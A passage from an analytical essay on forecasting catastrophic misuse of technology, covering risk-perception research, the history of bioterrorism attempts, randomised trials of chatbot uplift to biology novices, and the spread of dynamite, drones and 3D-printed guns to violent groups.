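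| Event | Public | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |

The public was the most pessimistic group about nuclear war and the least pessimistic about AI, so it isn't simply more fearful than specialists. The AI question also covers accidents. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and mentioned deliberate weaponisation less often.

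The public's 10% estimate for a nuclear catastrophe is also far below the 46% of people who told YouGov that a nuclear war was likely. The questions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the word "likely". Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

People's numerical estimates of risk can depend on the answer format. For a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the organisers also surveyed the public about human extinction. Estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. Percentages draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and very few people have practice with smaller ones. The public's 10% may therefore be little more than the lowest round number that didn't seem to understate the danger.

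Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares scores on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have known answers, including some on nuclear and biological weapons. The typical member of an educated public sample did about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but individually neither beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's views on the long-term risks. The superforecasters' 1% estimate for nuclear catastrophe may be right, but their record so far does not show that it is.

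Their estimates were not always low. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median specialist among the same participants expected two biological attacks by non-state actors to kill at least 1,000 people each by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected one. No such attack is on record. Expecting one attack implies about a 63% chance of at least one, if attacks are independent. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, applied to the record since 1970, gives about 35%. Most participants evidently thought new technology would make the future worse than the past.

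### Dread, recall and detailed scenarios

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of risk specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused, but ordinary people's did not.

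Slovic then had people rate a longer list of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Two groups of qualities explained most of the differences between hazards. The first, which Slovic called dread, combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

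People can fear a technology without overestimating its usual death toll. When Slovic's team asked for the number of deaths in an average year, the public gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list, but many expected tens of thousands of deaths in a disastrous year. They were judging the worst case, which is defensible when rare events cause most of the deaths. Slovic's hazards were mostly accidents and everyday risks, so applying the results to misuse takes some extrapolation, but they do fit the terrorism polls. Mueller and Stewart estimate that over half a century, the average American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about one in 4 million per year. The chance of being murdered is about 200 times higher, yet people worry about the two roughly equally.

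People misjudge frequency when some examples come to mind more easily than others. In a 1973 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read out lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. When asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Slovic and his colleagues found a similar error with causes of death. Strokes killed nearly twice as many Americans as all accidents combined, but about 80% of people thought accidents killed more. News coverage probably contributes, because newspapers report accidents and murders far more often than strokes. An attack that dominates the news for weeks will therefore seem more common than thousands of frauds that get no coverage.

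Adding detail can also make an event seem more likely, although it can only make the event less likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations at 0.14% on average. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the second scenario includes the break that the first group was asked about. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The invasion supplied a reason for the break that the first group had apparently not thought of.

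A 1993 experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues found the same effect with terrorism. People offered to pay about $14 on average for flight insurance covering death from terrorism, but others offered only about $12 for insurance covering death from any cause. Panetta's speech about derailed trains and poisoned water had the same effect, whether or not he intended it.

Long lists of scenarios can also inflate the total risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. They put weapons and cyberattacks made with AI at 21%. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The risks overlap heavily, so the true total is lower, but the same experts probably wouldn't have given anything near 85% if asked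 directly about a catastrophe of any kind.

### What can bias specialists and officials

Specialists know more than the public, but their work may depend on the danger seeming serious. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. She argues that the people who understand the risks best rarely write about them in public, and that the advocacy groups who do write have incentives to focus on the worst cases. That is plausible, but laboratory workers have interests too, since stricter rules on dangerous research would apply to them. Incentives are a reason to check a forecast, but they don't prove it wrong. For example, the specialists who forecast proliferation in 1988 and 1997 had career reasons to exaggerate, yet they were more accurate than the generalists.

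The choice of panel is a more concrete problem. Lugar picked people he knew, and many of their answers also bunched around 50%. The 2022 tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Its biology specialists gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.8%. But only seven of the specialists completed the final survey, and Williams warns against treating them as representative of the field.

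Officials have a different incentive, because they expect more blame for missing an attack than for a false alarm. Suppose an official thinks an attack has probability p, expects blame M for failing to warn of one that happens, and expects blame F for a warning that proves false. Warning is the safer choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an attack brings 19 times as much blame as a false alarm, an official who wants to minimize blame should warn whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. Up to 19 out of 20 warnings would be false alarms, even if the official judged every probability perfectly. The blame isn't always so lopsided. American intelligence agencies drew heavy criticism for their false alarm about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

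Fear after September 11 was at least partly sincere. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that every security expert had expected "dozens and dozens and multiyears of attacks like this." *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11* (Mueller and Stewart, 2012) reports that in 2006, 79% of experts in one poll still thought another attack on the scale of September 11 was certain or likely in the United States. None has happened in the twenty years since the poll.

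Mueller wrote in *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* that a "terrorism industry" stoked public fear, but by *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat* (Mueller, 2018) he thought that leaders and the media mostly respond to fears the public already has. The jump in concern in July 2005 fits his later view, since the London bombings could frighten people without any warning from American officials. But his paper with Stewart also shows concern rising when officials warned of an attack before the 2004 election. Mueller and Stewart also wrote that nothing will calm people who want to be afraid. *Putting Terror in Its Place* (Silverman, 2021) gives more reason for hope, reporting experimental evidence that context about the size of the risk reduces fear.

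### Warnings as calls to action

People who issue warnings often reply that they were trying to get someone to act, not to make a prediction, and that a smoke alarm is worth having even if it sometimes goes off for burnt toast. The official's formula supports this argument if M and F stand for society's losses instead of blame. When an attack would cause 19 times the loss of a needless precaution, and the precaution would prevent it, acting on a 5% chance is right, even if it leads to a long run of false alarms.

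The defence depends on false alarms doing little harm, which is not always true. Mueller and Stewart put the increase in American spending on homeland security since 2001 at well over $1 trillion. Hundreds of people also died on the roads after September 11 because they drove to avoid flying. The defence also doesn't cover warnings that state a probability. If a commission calls an attack "more likely than not" and the chance is actually 5%, the commission is wrong, even if the precautions are sensible.

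Even a low estimate of risk can justify action. The specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought a crisis communications network between nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, while the superforecasters said 15%. The specialists put the chance of at least 10 million deaths at 5% and the superforecasters put it at 1%, so the network would lower that chance by 1.25 and 0.15 percentage points, respectively. On average, this would save at least 125,000 lives by the specialists' figures and 15,000 by the superforecasters', and a communications network would be cheap for either benefit.

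## Skill: what published knowledge did not let attackers do

Repeating a published scientific method can require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Warnings about biological weapons have often overlooked this and assumed that anyone who can buy the materials can repeat the method. In 2002, virologists at the State University of New York published an account of building a live poliovirus from commercially available materials. Vogel examined what the work had required in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. The virologists had to prepare one ingredient themselves, and the experiment succeeded only after they had learned to judge by eye and feel when it was ready. People without that skill failed to repeat the experiment despite having the written protocol and free access to the materials. Even polio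 specialists found the skill hard to acquire.

Whole weapons programmes had the same trouble. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that information and expertise did not guarantee success in the American and Soviet programmes, because results also depended on management and on how scientists worked together. Secrecy made things worse by restricting who could learn from whom. Her 2014 book of the same title, reviewed by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, describes two kinds of tacit knowledge. Scientists can put the first kind into words, but in practice they pass it on only in person. They can't explain the second kind, and newcomers pick it up only through a long period of shared work. Both superpowers suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved production between sites. The book also discusses a bird flu experiment that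 caused alarm in 2011. The published report was eight pages long, but the team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years carrying it out.

Jacques Hymans admired the book in his review but objected that it never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet according to the book, the Soviets began large-scale testing of their anthrax weapon only in the late 1980s. An army wants a weapon that works on schedule and spares its own troops, but a terrorist may not care about either. The history of state programmes may therefore make killing many people look harder than it is.

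*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues more loosely that if bioweapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. But most groups never tried, so their lack of success is poor evidence of difficulty, and the groups that did try are more informative.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried harder than any other non-state group to use biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, called it the only group up to then to have tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

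For years little was known about the cult's biological work, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues filled much of the gap by interviewing former leaders of the cult, including some on death row. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the project, summarized their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

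In 1990 the cult made perhaps 450 tonnes of a liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. Members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, hoping it was deadly, but the strain it had was one used in vaccines. Neighbours complained about the smell, but again no one seems to have become ill.

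Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained dangerous bacteria, and that several later steps would probably have failed anyway. The cult's chief biologist knew about viruses, which did not prepare him to work with bacteria. Richard Danzig, the former US navy secretary who led the interview project, said such work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). By contrast, he said chemists with the right training could follow a recipe.

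Aum did make the nerve agent sarin. Its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and made thousands ill. The toll was far smaller than the cult had hoped for, and smaller than many people would expect from nerve gas on crowded trains. The cult had built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but an accident shut it down the summer before the subway attack. In that attack, members carried the sarin onto five trains in plastic bags and pierced the bags with umbrella tips.

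Aum had other problems besides lack of skill. It avoided buying bacteria from legitimate collections because it feared that investigators would trace the purchase, and it dismantled its facilities in 1990 because it expected a police raid. Senior members also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. Bleek blames the failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns against generalising from such a peculiar group. A better-run organisation might have got further. Aum also kept trying after every failure.

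Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, believed the warnings. In a passage that Eden and colleagues quote from the book, he wrote that the enemy "drew our attention" to biological weapons by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Warnings that overstated how easy the weapons were to make may therefore have encouraged at least one group to look into them.

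### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Olvera counts this as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. If that is correct, one specialist killed more people with a biological agent, five, than a rich organisation with thousands of members, which killed none. Ivins already had the skill, the bacteria and the equipment, and his job gave him a reason to use them. The FBI's evidence included the unusual number of late nights he spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted.

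No court tested this evidence, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI had earlier investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. In 2011 a US National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the laboratory work and found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove it. Other people had access to the flask.

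The attacker was probably an insider even if the FBI named the wrong person. Only a limited number of laboratories held the strain used, which fits the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's view that the spores came from a biodefence laboratory. Two cases are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that forecasters should pay more attention to how many people have professional training and access than to how many can read a scientific paper. They also suggest that background checks on terrorist groups' purchases would miss insiders, an important kind of attacker.

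### Three papers that caused alarm

The poliovirus paper began a series of similar controversies. Critics next asked whether openly publishing research on the 1918 influenza virus, and later on bird flu, would give terrorists a recipe (PRI, 2016). In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by post.

No one is publicly known to have used any of these three papers in an attack. The last column of the table gives the highest yearly risk compatible with the record, calculated with the exact form of the rule of three.

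| Publication | Why it caused alarm | Years to 2026 | Known misuse | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic poliovirus, 2002 | A live virus made without any natural viral material | 24 | None | 12% |
| Reconstructed 1918 influenza, 2005 | The original virus killed about 50 million people | 21 | None | 13% |
| Synthetic horsepox, 2018 | The method might also work for smallpox | 8 | None | 31% |

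The record is evidence against the prediction that terrorists would copy these experiments within a few years. It does not show that the yearly risk is tiny, especially for horsepox, or that lack of skill stopped people. An attacker would have little reason to choose polio, since most people are vaccinated against it, and the record would look the same whether nobody tried or several people tried and failed in private. The failed attempts to repeat the polio experiment are better evidence about skill, because the people who made them had the materials and wanted to succeed.

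The horsepox work also poses a problem for the argument from tacit knowledge. A World Health Organization advisory committee reported that it had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. But the team's leader had long experience with viruses of this family, and what seems unexceptional to such a person may be very hard for anyone else. NC State's *The Devil's in the Details* reports that Vogel does not consider synthetic biology ripe for terrorists to exploit, but that she also warns of significant gaps in what is known about the everyday laboratory work.

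### How many people could do it

Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse published viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, put the total at 40 to 70.

| Assumption | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 biology faculty and doctoral students | 400,000–700,000 people, including industry staff |
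| Knowledge | 75% can do the basic genetic work, and about a third of those with equipment could work out the rest | 10% could turn an assembled genome into a live virus |
| Equipment | 20–30% have access | 1 laboratory in 10 has it |
| Long unsupervised access | No reduction | 1 person in 100 has it |
| Result | 6,000–10,000 | 40–70 |

Most of the gap comes from supervision. Without his assumption that only one person in a hundred could run a secret project for several hundred days, Montague's answer would have been 4,000 to 7,000. Sharkey thinks including private companies would multiply his own figure by 1.5 to 3, so the two would still disagree about knowledge and equipment, but their figures would differ by a factor of a few instead of a hundred or more. According to Olvera, the two experts disagreed mainly about how hard it is to turn a genome into a live virus and whether colleagues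 would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

Both calculations are rough. Multiplying Sharkey's percentages gives 5,000 to 7,500, slightly below the range he stated. Montague treats knowledge and equipment as unrelated, although people who know how to make live viruses tend to work in laboratories equipped for it. If all of them did, his answer would rise to between 400 and 700. In a model of bioterrorism, Righetti assumes that about 20% of people with laboratory-based biology doctorates could synthesise a virus. None of these estimates comes from testing what people can do.

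### What novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless type of virus in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts and received safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

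The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The chatbots ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both a large reduction and a more than twofold increase.

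Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed with the internet and 27% with chatbots. They overestimated how well novices would do in general and expected a large benefit from chatbots that did not appear. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit, though, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

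The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

| Measure | Chatbots and internet | Internet only | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Growing human cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (P = 0.025) |
| Intermediate steps with the higher completion rate | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Consistent, but the steps are not independent |

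People with chatbots also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled data from all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is well within that interval.

Chatbots were least useful when participants needed exact genetic sequences and materials, which the models often got wrong. Heavy users did no better than light users at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

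Chatbots helped far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial, and some participants found a few of the test questions online. Still, the difference between the two results would fit with chatbots being good at supplying written knowledge and much worse at teaching manual skill.

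The laboratory trial also gives some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is such a high barrier. Nine of the 153 novices (6%) completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. More than half of those without chatbots learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. However, participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or hide their work. They also did each task separately, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. An attacker working alone would have none of these advantages, so their chance of success is probably far below 6%.

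Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models in the laboratory trial came out in August 2025, when the trial was almost over, and companies have since released several more capable generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the newer models make it even less suitable as one.

### Whether the barrier is wearing away

Many officials expect new technology to make expertise unnecessary, a process Vogel calls "deskilling". In 2009 the US National Security Council predicted that barriers of expertise and cost would keep falling, allowing many of the country's adversaries to obtain potent biological weapons. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, reported that the cost of synthetic DNA had dropped more than 250-fold in ten years, and argued that this allowed a wider range of people to create pathogen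 genomes.

Vogel replies that cheap materials do not remove the need for skilled teams. Ten researchers and three outside companies worked for several years on the J. Craig Venter Institute's 2008 assembly of a small bacterium's genome. She also cites case studies in which biotechnology innovations typically took 35 years to become useful. But the 2008 assembly broke a record, so it was hard by definition and is weak evidence of whether older methods have become easier. Older methods matter more to a would-be attacker because many dangerous pathogens have much smaller genomes than that bacterium.

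Difficulty judging when an ingredient was ready held up the polio experiment, and cheaper DNA would not have solved that problem. Companies that sell finished ingredients, or robots that carry out whole procedures, could solve such problems. Olvera, who is generally sceptical about AI and biological weapons, accepts that automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. Eden and colleagues consider the same possibility for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that became available in 2012 and made precise changes to DNA much easier. They point out that its effect depends on how much tacit knowledge it still requires.

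Nobody has measured how fast the barrier is falling. Repeating the 2025 trial every year or two, with more participants, would measure this directly. If the internet-only group improved, the cause would probably be simpler methods and better kits, but if only the chatbot group improved, it would more likely be AI.

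## Access: what happened when drones, printed guns and explosives became easy to get

Making a virus takes rare skill, but the main obstacle to using a simple weapon is getting hold of one. That obstacle can disappear within a few years once companies start selling a cheap and useful product. *Power to the People* (2019), by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, tries to explain which inventions then spread to terrorists and insurgents.

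*Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin 2020), an article based on the book, contrasts closed and open innovation. In closed innovation, governments pay for expensive systems such as nuclear weapons and radar and keep them secret. In open innovation, anyone can buy the new product and find uses the inventor never intended. Cronin thinks the present is more like the late nineteenth century, when people could buy explosives at a hardware shop, than the twentieth.

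*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a book review, lists the traits that violent groups look for in a weapon. They want it to be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry, easy to hide and effective. It also helps if the weapon suits many situations, combines well with other new technologies, has symbolic value and can be used in unexpected ways.

The political scientist Deborah Avant objects, in Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), that almost all of these traits also make an invention good for peaceful purposes. If so, many products that nobody ever turns into weapons will fit the list too. Cronin replies that she chose dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle because they stood out, and that she also examined explosives that failed to catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. Those cases help, but a proper test would need inventions that had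 all the traits and that violent groups ignored. The word "effective" is also somewhat circular, since people often learn whether a weapon is effective only after someone has used it.

The Kalashnikov does not fit the theory well, because the Soviet Union developed it in a secret programme and would not share it even with North Korea during the Korean War. It reached rebels around the world after Soviet leaders began using it to win over allies and factories opened in China, Egypt and eastern Europe. Its spread depended on government decisions and hardly at all on tinkerers.

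### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in mining and construction. Competitors copied it, producing as many as 125 varieties, and in Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound. Governments were slow to restrict it because mines and railways depended on it.

Large bombing campaigns began about fourteen years after the patent. Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881. Irish nationalists known as Fenians attacked Britain that decade, and one of their bombs injured 70 people on the London underground in 1883, according to Jensen's *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*. Anarchist attacks were still isolated in the 1880s and became more severe in the 1890s.

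By then, the fear of anarchist attacks was greater than the danger. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) describes how newspapers linked unrelated attacks into a single story, and how officials came to fear a grand plan, which did not exist, to kill every ruler and destroy Western civilisation. Jensen counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia from 1880 to 1914, with weapons of all kinds. On that count, anarchists killed fewer than five people a year on average.

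Cronin's database contains 1,291 bombings. *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023) dates the wave of bombings from 1867 to 1934. If the database covers the whole wave, that is about 19 a year worldwide, enough to call the misuse regular. Anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States over the same period. These counts must leave out a lot of ordinary crime. In 1908 the New York Times reported about one bombing a month in Chicago, and at that rate the city alone would have reached 216 in eighteen years.

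Most of the 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory, and Hammes concludes that the attacks followed the spread of production. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a circle with a 150-mile radius is larger than England and Wales together, and manufacturers built their factories near mines and industrial cities, where many anarchists and striking workers also lived. The figure would be more informative if compared with the share of the whole population that lived equally close to a factory.

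Russia is a better test of how much access matters. Dynamite had been available there for decades, but Jensen finds no anarchist terrorism before the revolution of 1905, when state authority temporarily collapsed. In 1906 and 1907 political killers murdered about 4,000 people, and one historian estimates that anarchists were responsible for at least half. The supply of explosives had not changed nearly enough to explain the increase.

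Historians disagree about what ended the bombings elsewhere. Hammes, following Cronin, credits regulation in Europe and says that American bombings went on until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium passed laws on explosives between 1883 and 1886, before the worst decade. Britain largely escaped anarchist terrorism, but it also had strong trade unions and good detectives. In Spain, bombings continued after the country passed harsh laws in the 1890s. Jensen thinks that violence fell in Italy and France after 1900 mainly because unions and socialist parties gave angry workers another outlet, with some help from police informers.

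In the United States, the deadliest bomb of the anarchist wave killed 38 people on Wall Street in 1920. The Star Tribune suggests that Soviet communism did the most to end the attacks, by drawing radicals away from anarchism, and that police raids and deportations also contributed. The attacks ended even though Americans could still buy dynamite easily for decades afterwards.

Dynamite also changed who the victims were more than how many there were. Between 1894 and 1912, anarchists assassinated seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers or members of their families, all with blades or guns. According to American Heritage's *Terrorism Revisited*, the bombs thrown in the 1890s into an opera house, a church and the French parliament frightened ordinary people more than such killings did. But attacks that killed bystanders were not new. In 1867 the Fenians killed 12 people in London with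 gunpowder, more than any single one of their dynamite bombs killed in Britain.

### Drones in war zones

Warnings about terrorist drones came well before the attacks. Aum Shinrikyo bought remote-controlled helicopters in the 1990s, hoping to spray poison from them, but crashed them. In 2004 the Russian arms control researcher Eugene Miasnikov published a report on how terrorists might use small unmanned aircraft. In 2008 researchers at RAND expected drones to be a niche threat, because attackers had simpler ways to do most of the same things. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man who planned to attack the Pentagon with explosives on a model aircraft.

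Regular drone attacks began around 2016, a few years after companies started selling cheap, ready-to-fly quadcopters with cameras. Islamic State used both shop-bought and homemade drones against Iraqi forces. In 2017 it flew 70 missions in 24 hours, which Hammes says almost halted Iraqi military movement. Its campaign shrank as it lost territory later that year, but by then other groups had copied the idea.

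*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by the political violence monitor ACLED, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once over five years. They include militias and gangs as well as terrorists. In 2025 such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries.

The number of groups that start using drones in attacks each year may be falling, although ACLED calls the growth exponential. Of ACLED's 469 groups, 58 first used drones in attacks in 2025. If nearly all the others began after 2020, an average of about 100 groups started each year from 2021 to 2024. Groups that already have drones are using them more.

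Drone use can rise quickly once it starts, as it did in Colombia. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two sets of figures.

| Drone attacks in Colombia | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED's count | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Defence ministry's count | 0 | 61 | 333 |

The counts differ by a factor of two, but both show the same sudden rise. A forecast for 2024 based on the 2023 figures would have been one attack or none.

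Africa is at an earlier stage. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes groups that began with surveillance and later moved on to attacks. More than 90% of the world's non-state drone attacks still happen in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

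Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan's civil war in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Deaths were seven times as high as in 2024 while attacks rose by 81%, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people. The total doesn't separate the army's attacks from those of its paramilitary enemy. ACLED says the army gets its drone technology from foreign states, while the paramilitaries get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Much of this equipment is military, so the death toll is little evidence of what a group can do with a drone from a shop.

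### Drones in countries at peace

In September 2017 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the Senate that he expected terrorist drone attacks to reach the United States "imminently". A year later the bureau predicted that someone would use a drone to attack a vulnerable target such as a mass gathering. Nine years after the first warning, no terrorist is known to have killed anyone with a drone in the United States. The 2017 forecast was a false alarm by any ordinary meaning of "imminently". The 2018 forecast had no deadline, so it could still come true.

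Attackers have tried to kill national leaders with drones. In 2018 two drones carrying explosives exploded near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although some suspect his government staged the attack. In 2021 drones dropped explosives on the home of Iraq's prime minister, who survived. The security consultancy Solace Global forecast "a realistic possibility" that a drone would kill a political leader or other high-profile figure in 2025 (*Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025*, 2025).

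British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a chance of 40% to 50%. If the consultancy meant the same, and the question covers only national leaders and non-state attackers, the forecast scores about 0.20, because there is no known case in 2025. That is slightly better than the score for answering 50%. A more literal reader might count the militant commanders Israeli drones killed in Lebanon, which would mean the forecast came true.

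There is also no known case of a non-state group killing ten or more people with a drone in a country at peace. Good quadcopters have been widely available for only thirteen years, however, so the yearly risk of such an attack could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). The wars are more informative than this short record because they show that hundreds of groups can arm a drone. Lack of access to drones is therefore probably not what has kept peaceful countries safe. A lone attacker in a peaceful city usually lacks the explosives, places to practise and soldiers to aim at that an insurgent army has, and can choose easier weapons.

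### Printed guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, an American law student and gun-rights activist, published the design of the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely on a 3D printer. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that terrorists, felons and violent husbands could open a gun factory in a garage. The State Department made Wilson take the files down within days, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times.

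For several years, there were very few reported arrests connected with printed guns. The trade website 3DPrint.com, which collects reports of these arrests around the world, found one in 2013. *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023* gives a total of 342 by the middle of 2024, with 136 in the ten years from 2013 to 2022, 142 in 2023 and 64 in the first half of 2024.

The recent rise in arrests linked to 3D-printed guns has been uneven. According to *3D Printed Gun-Related Arrests Double from 2022*, there were 108 arrests in the first half of 2023 and only 34 in the second. The first half of 2024 was about 40% below the first half of 2023. Counts taken from news reports depend on what journalists cover. They also depend on the law, because printing a gun is a serious crime in Australia but often legal in the United States.

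Cronin's traits explain the delay fairly well. The Liberator was easy to hide, but it fired one shot at a time and was liable to break, so it was neither simple to use nor effective. From about 2020, enthusiasts published designs for semi-automatic guns that worked much better, and printers became cheaper. Many of the newer guns combine a printed plastic frame with ordinary metal parts.

American police recovered about 20,000 suspected "ghost guns" (guns without serial numbers) in 2021, roughly ten times as many as in 2016. People had built most of these from kits of factory-made parts. Police recover far fewer printed guns, though that number has also grown. Michigan Public (2025) reports that 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to a study by Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control.

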